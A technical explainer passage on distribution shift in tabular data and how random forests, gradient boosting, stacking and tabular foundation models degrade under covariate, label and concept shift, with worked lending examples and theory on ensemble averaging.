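# How Ensembles of Tabular Models Perform under Distribution Shift

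## Types of data drift and types of tabular ensemble

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, with one row for each loan applicant, patient or transaction and one column for each recorded fact. A tabular model learns from rows with known outcomes, called labels, and then predicts the labels of new rows from their other columns, called features. Lenders use such models to estimate which borrowers will default, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will be readmitted within a month. Many of the best tabular models are ensembles, which combine many predictors, often hundreds of decision trees, into one prediction.

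All of them rely on the new rows resembling the old ones. When the resemblance fails, accuracy usually falls, and how far it falls depends on what has changed. The formal account starts from the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting a row with features x and label y. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how common each kind of row is, and P(y|x) is how common each label is among rows of that kind. Distribution shift, or data drift, is any difference in the joint distribution of rows and labels between training and use. People tend to say "drift" when the difference develops over time.

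### What can change

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a lender meets a different mix of applicants, but each kind of applicant behaves as before. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the rule the model learned is no longer correct. Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of the labels, while P(x|y) stays the same; it relies on factoring the joint distribution as P(y) · P(x|y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) bases the choice of description on the direction of causation. A disease causes symptoms, so a rise in the number of sick people is naturally a label shift. A cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so a change in behaviour patterns is naturally a covariate shift.

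Suppose a lender records one feature, whether an applicant is in group A or group B. In A, 10% of people default, and in B, 60% do. The most accurate model predicts "repays" for everyone in A and "defaults" for everyone in B, which is right for 90% of A and 60% of B. If 80% of applicants are from A and 20% are from B, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

Now the lender opens branches elsewhere and the mix becomes 20% A and 80% B. Each group still defaults at the same rate, but accuracy drops to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 because more customers now come from group B, whose outcomes are harder to predict. No model that uses only group membership can do better, because predicting the more common outcome in each group is already the best choice, and retraining would return the same rule. The default rate has risen from 20% to 50%, so the covariate shift has also changed the label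 frequency. This is still not label shift in the strict sense, because P(x|y) has changed too, with group A's share of the defaulters falling from 40% to 4%.

Under label shift, the overall default rate changes, here from 20% to 50%, while A's share of the defaulters stays at 40% and its share of the repayers at 90%. The mix of applicants becomes 65% A and 35% B, and the default rates within the groups rise to about 31% and 86%, so both P(x) and P(y|x) change. The old rule is still the best one, with an accuracy of 0.75, but a model that gives members of A a 10% chance of default now underestimates their risk by a factor of about three. The model is no longer calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities no longer match the observed frequencies.

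In the last case, the mix is 80/20 again, but A's default rate rises to 70%, say because the main local employer has closed. A frozen model, one that the lender leaves unchanged after deployment, still predicts "repays" for A and has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. A model refitted on new data predicts "defaults" for everyone and has an accuracy of 0.68, which is much better but still below the earlier 0.84.

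Test rows from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and test rows from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). The model must not have trained on either. The shift gap is the ID score minus the OOD score, so a positive gap is a drop in performance. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) subtracts in the opposite order, so its drops are negative. Besides accuracy, many studies report ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case (here a defaulter) above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

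| Situation | Mix A/B | Default rate | Accuracy of the frozen model | Best possible accuracy | Shift gap in accuracy | ROC AUC of the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80/20 | 20% | 0.84 | 0.84 | – | 0.75 |
| Covariate shift | 20/80 | 50% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Label shift | 65/35 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| Concept shift | 80/20 | 68% | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

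Label shift does not change ROC AUC, which depends only on how the model's scores are distributed among defaulters and among repayers, and both distributions stay the same. The accuracy column shows a loss under the same shift. A study that reports only ROC AUC can therefore find a shift harmless when a study that reports accuracy does not.

The shift gap also combines unavoidable loss with loss from keeping an outdated rule. All of the 0.18 under covariate shift is unavoidable, while 0.32 of the 0.48 under concept shift comes from keeping the old rule. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) separates the two with relative regret, which divides the old model's error on the new data by the lowest error any model of the same class could reach there, then subtracts one. For the lender, relative regret is 0.34/0.34 − 1 = 0 under covariate shift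 and 0.64/0.32 − 1 = 1, or 100%, under concept shift.

The gap can also be negative, meaning that accuracy rises under shift. If the mix in the covariate example changes from 20/80 to 80/20 instead, accuracy rises by 0.18. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) covers eight supply-chain prediction tasks, and accuracy rose between validation and test on six of them, in one case by 63.4 points. Accuracy can rise when the shifted data contain more of the majority class, because that class is easy to guess.

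### Why real shifts are usually mixtures

The lender example was constructed so that each type of shift occurs separately. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered simultaneous changes in P(x) and P(y|x) rarer than the pure types, and so hard as to be impossible to solve. Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, hold that in almost all real cases the shift is an unknown mixture of all three forms.

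Later measurements support Gardner's side, with concept shift accounting for the larger part of the accuracy loss. Liu and colleagues trained models on one place or period and tested them on another, using US census data and traffic records, and split each loss of accuracy into a part due to P(x) and a part due to P(y|x). When a model of public health coverage was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, accuracy fell by 16.5 points, 62% of it due to P(y|x). Among 169 source-target pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, P(y|x) was the main cause in most (the paper gives 80% in one passage and 87.2% in another). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged version of the study with eight datasets and 172 pairs, again found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common. The sample consists largely of moves between places, so it is weaker evidence about slow change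 within one place. The only natural shift in the 2023 data where P(x) dominated was over time, from 2010 to 2017.

Liu and colleagues conjecture that the reason is missing columns. A photograph contains nearly everything needed to label it, whereas a row of census data leaves out most of what determines a person's income. In the lender example, suppose that 90% of group A have jobs and default 2% of the time, and the other 10% are out of work and default 82% of the time. Together they default 10% of the time, as before. If the employer closes and the share out of work rises to 85%, A's default rate becomes 70%, although the default rates among employed and unemployed people have not changed. This is concept shift for a lender with no employment column, but covariate shift for a lender with one. A model that used the column would still have an accuracy of 0.84 on group A, while the accuracy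 of the model without it falls to 0.30.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the causal process has changed. In its medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severity is unrecorded and its distribution changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes even though the treatment's effect does not. Different causes can produce the same change in P(x, y) but require different remedies.

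How the training rows were selected can also determine the type of drift. A lender keeps every applicant's form but learns the outcome only for those it approved. If approval depended only on columns in the table, approved applicants differ from all applicants only in P(x). If approval also depended on a loan officer's impression that was not recorded in the table, and that impression was related to default, P(y|x) differs as well. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) uses the same distinction to construct test cases. Selecting concrete samples by curing age, which is one of the inputs, gives a pure covariate shift. Selecting air-quality readings by calendar date, which is not an input, lets seasons and ageing sensors change P(y|x) too.

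Concept shift is harder to measure when a kind of row is absent from one of the two datasets. If the lender had always refused group B, its records would hold no default rate for B, so no one could tell whether that rate had changed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift can then take any value. They propose pairing training rows with nearby rows from the new data and comparing the label distributions across each pair. This always yields a number, but the number depends on what counts as near. Liu and colleagues instead restrict the comparison to rows that are reasonably common in both datasets. With either method, the amount of concept shift is definite only where the two datasets overlap.

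### Missing columns and drift over time

The set of columns can change between training and use, which *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) calls feature shift. For example, a weather station may lose or gain a sensor. Most models need the same columns they trained on, so in practice users drop new columns and fill lost ones with the training mean for numbers or the most common value for categories. If the lender's group column went missing at the 80/20 mix, every applicant would be entered as A, the model would predict "repays" for everyone, and accuracy would fall from 0.84 to 0.80. *TabFSBench* tests only the loss of columns, since extra ones generally do no harm.

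When data changes over time, the pace of the change matters as much as its type. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates sudden drift with a sensor that is replaced by one with a different calibration, and incremental drift with a sensor that slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old pattern keeps reappearing for a while, as when a reader of property news buys a house and moves on to holiday homes but still returns to the old interest at times. Drift can also recur, as when an old fashion comes back. A single odd reading is an outlier and calls for no adaptation.

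Papers define some types of drift differently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gives each drift a start, an end and a width, which is zero for sudden drift, and uses "gradual" only for a period in which the old and new distributions coexist. In *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), "gradual" means only that the change over any set period stays below some limit, while "incremental" means steady movement away from the old state and towards the new one, as with patterns of credit card fraud. Two experiments on "gradual drift" may therefore have tested different kinds of change.

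Names for the types of shift also vary, particularly in work on data streams, where rows arrive continuously. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Gama and colleagues call a change in P(y|x) "real concept drift" and a change in P(x) "virtual drift". Barboza and colleagues use "distributional shift" for a change in P(y|x) alone, a name easily confused with the general term "distribution shift". Label shift is often called "prior probability shift", the term Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer.

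A change in P(x) is visible as soon as the new rows arrive, but a pure change in P(y|x) doesn't alter the inputs, so it can't be seen until the labels arrive. A lender whose group A has begun to default at 70% receives the same kinds of applications as last year and learns of the change only when the loans go bad, perhaps months later. Drift detectors, which are programs that monitor a model's errors or inputs for signs of change, can't detect such a change before the labels arrive either.

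### How each type of ensemble produces a prediction

Most tabular ensembles are built from decision trees. A tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to a row's features, such as whether income is below 30,000, until the row reaches an endpoint, or leaf. The tree predicts the average label of the training rows in that leaf, so its predictions are constant outside the range of its training data. A single large tree fits its training rows closely, but removing a few of those rows can produce a quite different tree.

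Bagging makes use of that instability. It draws a random sample of the training rows, with replacement and as large as the original set, and grows a tree on it. It repeats this several hundred times and averages the trees' predictions. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct rows, so the trees make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. A random forest adds more variety by letting each split choose from only a random subset of the columns. The order of the trees doesn't matter because no tree depends on another.

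Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, and each new tree h corrects the errors of the running total F:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η · hₘ(x)

Here η is a small step size, often around 0.1. For the lender at the 80/20 mix, boosting can begin by predicting the overall default rate of 20% for everyone. The errors, label minus predicted probability, then average −0.1 in group A and +0.4 in group B. The first tree splits on group and moves the predictions to about 19% for A and 24% for B. (These figures use an XGBoost-style update on the log-odds scale, without penalty terms.) The next tree fits the remaining errors, and after enough rounds the predictions settle near 10% and 60%. The three common implementations are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which Cheng and colleagues treat as the state of the art among tree-based models. Each tree in a boosted ensemble corrects the predictions made so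 far, so unlike a tree in a random forest, it is not a usable predictor on its own.

Stacking combines models of any kind, such as a random forest, a boosted ensemble and a neural network. The modeller splits the training rows into, say, five parts, trains each model on four and predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every row has predictions from models that were not trained on it. A combining model, often a logistic regression, then learns to predict the label from those predictions. Predicting only held-out rows prevents a model that has memorised its training rows from appearing far more accurate than it is. The combining model uses the training distribution to learn how much to rely on each model.

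Post-hoc ensembling does something similar with a simpler procedure. The modeller takes a library of trained models, typically left over from a search for good settings, and chooses weights for them using validation rows kept out of training. A common greedy method repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the validation score of the average, and it can pick the same model more than once. If ten rounds pick three models six times, three times and once, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This choice can be misled when the validation rows no longer resemble the rows in use. Suppose the lender's data has other columns besides group, and one model is right for 90% of A and 40% of B while another is right for 80% of A and 60% of B. The first model is more accurate on validation rows that are 80% A and 20% B (0.80 against 0.76), but less accurate if the rows in use are 20% A and 80% B (0.50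 against 0.64).

Tabular foundation models do away with training on the user's table altogether. They are neural networks which their developers pretrain on very many tables, and which predict on a new table by reading its labelled rows as input. In *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), which applies the best-known one, TabPFN, the network receives the training features, the training labels and the test features together and returns every test prediction in a single pass, with no change to its weights. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) likens this to a user who gives ChatGPT a few worked examples before the real question. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, write the quantity that the network approximates as

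p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ

where D is the set of labelled rows and θ is one possible process that could have generated them. In words, the prediction is an average over all the processes in the pretraining mix, each weighted by how well it accounts for the rows at hand. That already makes it an ensemble of a sort, although no separate members exist. Some versions are ensembles in the ordinary sense too: TabPFN-3, according to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), combines several estimators, and the same work reports that these models now frequently match or beat boosted trees. The field moves quickly, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) has since followed.

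During pretraining, the labelled rows and the rows to predict always come from the same synthetic process, so the network's design assumes that no shift has occurred, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. If a lender supplies last year's labelled rows, the network will keep predicting a default rate near 10% for group A after the true rate has reached 70%. Replacing them with this year's rows updates the predictions immediately, without retraining, provided the lender already has this year's outcomes.

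## What theory says about averaging models under shift

Averaging several models lowers their squared error by an amount given by an exact formula, which holds however the data have shifted. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for neural networks and noted that it applies to any other kind of predictor. Squared error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the label is 1 or 0 and the prediction is a probability, so a model that gives a future defaulter a 20% chance of default has a squared error of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

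### The ambiguity decomposition

Let several models predict f₁, f₂ and so on for the same row, let F be the mean of their predictions, and let y be the label. Each model's error expands around the mean:

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − F)² + 2(fᵢ − F)(F − y) + (F − y)²

Now average both sides over the models. The middle term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

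(F − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − F)²

An ensemble's error equals its members' average error minus their average squared disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The same rule holds for weighted averages if the weights are positive and sum to one, as in a post-hoc ensemble with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It does not apply to the trees in a boosted ensemble, because boosting adds their outputs instead of averaging them.

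Suppose two models give a loan applicant default probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, so that the ensemble predicts 0.4.

| Outcome | Error of the 0.2 model | Error of the 0.6 model | Members' average error | Ensemble's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant defaults (1) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Applicant repays (0) | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The gain is 0.04 either way, because each prediction lies 0.2 from the mean and 0.2² = 0.04. It does not depend on the label, so a modeller can compute it on new rows before outcomes arrive. The derivation also made no assumption about where the row came from, so the identity holds for every row and for the average over any set of rows, shifted or not.

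### The gain under concept shift and covariate shift

Under pure concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so a frozen ensemble's members disagree exactly as much as before. Suppose an ensemble's two members predict default probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 for every applicant in a large group. If 10% of the applicants default, the members' average squared error is 0.22 and the ensemble's is 0.18. If 70% default, the errors are 0.34 and 0.30. Both rise by 0.12, so the ensemble is as sensitive to the shift as its average member. Averaging still reduces the error by 0.04, but that is now 12% of the members' error, down from 18%.

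Covariate shift can change the gain because it changes the mix of rows. Suppose two models predict 0.2 and 0.6 on familiar rows, where the ambiguity is 0.04, and 0.1 and 0.9 on unfamiliar rows, where it is 0.16. If unfamiliar rows go from 20% to 80% of the data, the average ambiguity rises from 0.064 to 0.136, and so does the gain. In general, subtracting the identity before the shift from the identity after it shows that the ensemble's error rises by the rise in its members' average error minus the rise in their ambiguity. So for squared error, an ensemble has a smaller shift gap than its average member exactly when its members disagree more, on average, after the shift.

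Models do not necessarily disagree more under distribution shift. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that strongly biased models compute nearly the same function, so they agree even outside the training set, and that low ambiguity (little disagreement among the models) does not imply low error. Decision trees can have this problem because their predictions are constant beyond the range of the training data. If income is the only feature and every training income is below 200,000, the trees of a forest disagree by the same amount at an income of two million as at 200,000. Their error may keep growing as income rises, while the gain from averaging them stays the same.

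The identity also doesn't imply that an ensemble beats its best member. In both rows of the table, one of the two models has a smaller error than the ensemble. The ensemble does beat both models over a group with a 40% default rate (0.24 against 0.28 for each). But at 10%, the 0.2 model has an error of 0.10, against 0.18 for the ensemble and 0.34 for the 0.6 model. At 70% the order reverses, and the errors are 0.22 for the 0.6 model, 0.30 for the ensemble and 0.46 for the 0.2 model. If the default rate rose from 10% to 70%, a lender that had picked the best model on old validation data would end up with the worst one. Averaging reduces the harm from a wrong choice, but the ensemble can have a larger error than the member that turns out to be best.

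This result applies to squared error and an ensemble that takes the mean of its members' predictions. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, write that it is "often erroneously cited as the reason why all ensembles work", and extend it to other measures of error. For cross-entropy, which penalises a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, an analogous identity holds if the ensemble combines its members by a normalised geometric mean instead of an arithmetic mean. For plain accuracy, they prove that no such identity can exist, because the difference between the members' average error rate and the ensemble's must depend on the labels, whatever the rule for combining them.

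Concept shift can make a majority vote less accurate than its average member. For example, if two models predict "repays" and one predicts "defaults", the majority predicts "repays". If the applicant repays, the members' average error rate is 1/3 and the majority's is 0. If the applicant defaults, the members' average is 2/3 and the majority's is 1. In a group of such applicants with a 10% default rate, voting lowers the error rate by about 27 percentage points. If the default rate rises to 70%, the same votes on the same applicants produce an error rate about 13 points higher than the members' average. A study that measures accuracy can therefore find that concept shift has eliminated an ensemble's benefit, while a study that measures squared error finds the benefit intact.

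### Why random trees need company where training data are thin

The identity takes the members' predictions as given, so it does not explain why models should disagree more on unfamiliar rows or how many of them an ensemble needs there. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) answers both questions for one family of randomised trees.

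Their analysis measures the severity of a covariate shift by its transfer exponent, which Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) introduced in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*. Around a point where new rows occur, the share of new rows within a small radius r, divided by the share of training rows within r, may grow as r shrinks. A shift has transfer exponent γ if this ratio stays below some constant times r^(−γ) around every such point. A smaller γ means an easier transfer.

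- If the ratio never exceeds a fixed number, γ is 0. The lender whose share of group B applicants goes from 20% to 80% is in this position, since no kind of applicant has become more than four times as common.
- If the training rows thin out towards some point, with a density proportional to x^γ near x = 0, while the new rows are spread evenly, the exponent is γ.
- If new rows occur where there are no training rows at all, γ is infinite, and old data are of almost no help there.

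The measure can change when the training and new data are swapped. Kpotufe and Martinet give the example of a cube and a flat slice through it. Training data that fill the cube allow transfer to new data on the slice, but the reverse is not possible because most of the cube would contain no training rows.

The leaves of a tree divide the feature space into cells. To become more accurate as data accumulate, the tree must use smaller cells, so that the rows in each are more alike. The transfer exponent governs how quickly the number of training rows in a cell falls as the cell shrinks. A cell with few rows gives a prediction with high variance, meaning that it changes a lot from one training sample to another.

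Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly study trees that place their cuts at random. Their main example is the Mondrian tree, whose cuts are parallel to the axes and don't depend on the data. With a single feature, the cell around a point extends a random distance on each side. These distances follow an exponential distribution, so short ones are the most common. Suppose the mean distance is 0.1, the lender has 1,000 training rows with a density of 3x² between 0 and 1, and a new applicant has x = 0. A cell that reaches 0.1 to the right contains 0.1³ = 0.001 of the training distribution, or one row on average, compared with 100 if the rows were evenly spread. The tree's prediction for this applicant would then typically rest on one outcome or none.

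Four such trees with independent cuts have cells around x = 0 that reach different distances, and the widest reaches 0.21 on average. Together the cells cover about 0.009 of the training distribution, or nine rows. The estimator in the paper averages the labels of all the rows that fall in any of the cells, counting a row once for each cell that contains it. Adding trees never shrinks this pool, so it never raises the measure that the paper uses to bound the variance, which is the average over new rows of 1 divided by the training share of the pooled cells. The pool grows because the cuts are random, since identical trees would have identical cells and add no rows to the pool.

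Pooling adds error because the wider pool contains rows that are less like the applicant. In the paper's error bound, this added error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of trees.

Its sharpest results are for a single feature, with new rows spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a training density proportional to x^α, where α is a whole number above 1.

- With α trees or fewer, the variance measure is infinite.
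- With α + 2 trees or more, the ensemble's error shrinks at the fastest rate that any method can achieve under that shift.

So for the density 3x², where α = 2, two trees are too few to control the measure and four are enough. Neither result covers three trees. The threshold comes from the rare event that every cell around a point near zero is tiny. The probability that all M cells reach less than a short distance t shrinks like t^M, whereas the reciprocal of the training share, averaged over new rows within t of zero, grows like 1/t^α. The average over all cases is finite only if the probability shrinks faster than the reciprocal grows, which requires M > α.

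Even an ensemble that reaches the best possible rate needs more data under shift. For a smooth relation between one feature and the label, the best rate without shift shrinks the error in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training rows, so a tenfold reduction takes about 32 times as many rows. Under shift, the same reduction takes 100 times as many rows at α = 2 and 1,000 times as many at α = 4. The shift makes a problem with one feature as hard as an unshifted problem with α features, and enlarging the ensemble does not change this.

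From these results Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly conclude that modellers can expect to need larger ensembles for more severe covariate shifts. When the variance measure is infinite, this method of proof gives no guarantee, but a small ensemble may still predict well. A forest of 500 trees would satisfy the condition on the number of trees for any α up to 498, so the theorem gives no reason to enlarge the forests that people already use. The error bound also contains a term that grows in proportion to the number of trees, so the paper's guarantees cover only ensembles that are not too large.

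Ensembles also compare less favorably with single models than the main result suggests. Earlier work had shown that a simple method that averages the outcomes of all training rows within a fixed distance of the new one reaches the same optimal rate without ensembling. Ensembling compensates for randomly cut cells, which are too often too small, but enlarging the cells of a single tree can also fix this. *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift* (2023) gives a procedure that merges one tree's cells and adapts to an unknown amount of shift. Linear models show a similar pattern even without shift. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports a 2023 proof by Patil and colleagues that none of the ensembles they considered beats a single well-tuned ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, because bagging indirectly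 restrains the model in the way the penalty does.

### How far the theorem is from forests and boosted trees in use

The proofs require each tree's cuts to be chosen independently of the training data, including the labels, and of the other trees. They also require training rows wherever new rows occur, a label that varies smoothly with the features, and no concept shift. However, the training set may mix old and new rows, and the modeller need not know which are which.

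An ordinary random forest breaks the first condition because each tree chooses the cuts that best separate the labels. It also averages the trees' predictions with equal weight, whereas the paper's estimator pools rows. More importantly, every leaf in the forest contains training rows. Where training data are sparse, a leaf extends until it includes some, so the forest's error there comes less from averaging too few rows than from averaging rows that are too far away. The trees probably share much of that error, and adding more trees will not remove it.

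XGBoost fits the theory even less well, because it sums trees that depend on one another as well as on the labels. The pooling argument doesn't apply within a single XGBoost model, although it may be relevant to averaging several complete ones.

Theory also exists for trees that use labels, but it covers milder shifts. *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference* (Young and Bühlmann, 2026) bounds the error of "honest" forests, in which each tree uses some rows to choose its cuts and different rows to compute its predictions. The new rows may follow any distribution, even one concentrated on a single point, but the training density must stay above a fixed positive level throughout the feature space. This rules out the thinning data that the Mondrian result depends on.

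Their analysis also applies to a common remedy for covariate shift, weighting each training row by how much more common rows like it have become. For a standard forest on independent rows, the weights make almost no difference once there is enough data, because rows in the same small leaf have nearly the same weight and equal weights leave an average unchanged. The lender's retraining under covariate shift returned the same rule for a related reason. When rows are correlated, such as repeated measurements of the same patients, a forest can gain from weighting them according to their correlation. But the best weights depend on the population where the forest will be used, and weights tuned by cross-validation on the training population can be arbitrarily poor elsewhere.

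### The error that all members share

Under concept shift the limit on averaging is more basic than any of these conditions. Consider the models that one training procedure could produce from different samples of the same old data. The bias is the difference between their average prediction and the truth, the variance is how widely they scatter around that average, and the covariance is how far two of them tend to err together. The expected squared error of an average of M such models is

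bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance

The number of models averaged, M, affects only the variance part of the expected error, not the bias. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer et al., 2022) shows how each kind of shift affects these two terms, assuming noise-free labels and models with almost no bias on their training distribution. Concept shift contributes to the bias, which is roughly the squared difference between the old and new rules relating features to labels, averaged over the new rows. Covariate shift contributes to the variance, which grows as the new inputs move away from the training inputs and which averaging reduces. Covariate shift also adds to the bias when new rows fall in regions with no training rows.

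Ramé and colleagues studied neural networks that classify images, and their variance result depends on an idealisation of very wide networks, so it cannot be applied directly to trees. The bias result is closer to plain arithmetic. Consistent with that result, they report that their method of combining networks did not help on a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label is reversed at test time.

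Suppose the lender's models, trained on old records, predict a default rate for group A that averages 0.10, with a variance of 0.0025 and a covariance of 0.0005 between any two models. While the true rate is 0.10, one model has an expected squared error of 0.0025 in estimating that rate, and an average of 100 models has about 0.0005, a reduction of about four-fifths. When the true rate becomes 0.70, a squared bias of 0.36 is added to both errors, which gives 0.3625 for one model and about 0.3605 for the ensemble. Averaging still reduces the error by about 0.002, but that is now less than 1% of one model's error.

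Greater variety among the members doesn't change this as long as they all learn from the old labels. The predictions of forests, boosted trees and neural networks may scatter more widely around 0.10 than those of 100 forests would, but more scatter doesn't move the centre to 0.70. Adding a tabular foundation model that reads only old rows doesn't move it there either. Wood and colleagues show that, for squared error, diversity cannot exceed the members' average variance. When they bagged regression trees on California house prices and increased the number of trees, the average bias and variance stayed constant and the whole improvement came from diversity.

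Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepBooTS*, use the same decomposition to argue that ensembles ease concept drift in time-series forecasting, which appears to contradict this. Their ensemble-like network performs 15.8% better on average than competing methods. But they assume the bias stays fixed while the distribution changes, and a change in P(y|x) is a change in the bias. Their argument supports a weaker claim, that averaging removes the part of the error that comes from unstable predictions, whatever else has changed. The benchmark gains may well reflect that reduction, but they also reflect a new network design.

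Adding a member trained on new labels can reduce an ensemble's error under shift, and ensembles for data streams depend on adding such members as outcomes arrive. Suppose the lender averages an old model that predicts 0.10 for group A with a new one that predicts 0.70, the true rate. The ensemble predicts 0.40. The members' squared errors are 0.36 and 0, which average 0.18, and subtracting their ambiguity of 0.09 gives the ensemble's squared error, 0.09. This is a quarter of the old model's error, but the new model alone would have had no error.

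## Experiments that inject a known shift into test data

Researchers can test these predictions by creating the shift themselves. They train models on one part of a dataset, change the rest in a controlled way, and compare the scores with and without the change. Since everything else stays the same, any drop in score must come from the change, and repeating the test at several strengths shows how quickly the score falls. Real shifts may not resemble the ones the researchers chose, however. The simplest versions of the test add random noise to the test rows or shuffle their values, as some work on Rashomon ensembles (groups of different models with about the same accuracy) does. More specific versions push inputs beyond the training range, change the rule that produces the labels, delete columns or add new types of fraud.

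### Why trees cannot follow a trend

Suppose a regression tree, which predicts a number instead of a class, is trained on four rows with x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and labels 10, 20, 30 and 40. If it grows until every row has its own leaf, it splits at x = 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Any new row with x above 3.5 falls into the same leaf as the last training row, so the tree predicts 40 at both x = 10 and x = 20. If the label keeps rising by 10 per unit of x, the correct values are 100 and 200.

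With bagging, about 32% of the trees are trained without the row with x = 4, and these trees predict 30 or less at x = 10. Averaging over many trees therefore gives a prediction of about 36, which is further from 100 than the single tree's 40. No tree has a split above 3.5, so the ensemble also predicts about 36 at x = 20.

Boosting does not help either. It starts from the mean label, 25, and with a step size of 0.1 the first tree raises the prediction for every x above 3.5 to 26.5. Later trees bring it close to 40, but each adds the same amount at x = 10 as at x = 20, so the predictions at those two points stay equal.

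scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the documentation page of a widely used machine-learning library, lists this among the disadvantages of trees. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) gives the general reason for forests: the prediction is always a weighted average of training labels, so it can never leave their range. The problem arose in a forecast of corn yields, because some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data.

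Boosted trees with several features can predict somewhat outside the range of the training labels. Suppose the training rows are (0, 0) with label 0, (1, 0) with label 10 and (0, 1) with label 10. Boosting with one-split trees learns to add 10 for each feature that equals 1, so it predicts 20 for the unseen row (1, 1), twice the highest training label. But it also predicts 20 for (5, 5), because its prediction is constant beyond the last split on each feature.

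In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict values above their training range, using 100 tables built from school word problems with labels computed by an exact program. They trained models on the 80% of rows with the lowest answers and tested them on the rest. With 102 training rows per table, 96% of the test answers were higher than every training answer. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the mean of the test labels every time, and negative for anything worse. The median R² was −4.30 for the random forest and between −3.35 and −5.22 for the three boosted ensembles. Predicting the highest training answer for every row scored −1.67. TabPFN v2.5, an earlier version of the tabular foundation model, reached 0.76, and a regression on squares and products of the inputs reached 0.94.

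In 82% of the test rows, every input was within its training range, so the difficulty came mostly from unfamiliar combinations of inputs. For example, the training data may include high prices and large quantities but no order with both. The labels also contain no noise and follow arithmetic rules, which favours models that can express a formula. The comparison shows what trees cannot represent, but it probably exaggerates their disadvantage on ordinary business data.

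To avoid constant predictions, a tree can hold a linear formula in each leaf instead of a single number, as *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) discusses. That paper also uses trees to choose the parameters of a separate forecasting formula, whose forecasts can go beyond the training range even when the parameters are constant. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* combines a forest with a penalised linear regression. All of these methods assume that the trend continues, which the training data cannot confirm.

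### How prediction intervals fail as the shift grows

Extrapolation is more dangerous when a model's output gives no indication of uncertainty. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal and colleagues tested whether the coverage of 95% prediction intervals, meaning the share of true values that fall inside them, stays at 95% as the shift becomes more severe. They compared 12 methods on seven public engineering datasets and repeated each run with five random seeds.

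Each dataset has a shift variable, such as a building's share of glazing or a ship's speed, and the benchmark has three levels of shift:

- With no shift, training and test rows are a random split of the same data.
- With soft shift, a row's chance of entering the training set falls as the shift variable rises. A row one standard deviation above the mean has an 18% chance, and a row one below has an 82% chance. Both sets cover the full range.
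- With hard shift, the training data stop at a threshold and all test rows lie beyond it. Two datasets have no such variable among their inputs, so their hard shift is a new type of engine fault or a later season.

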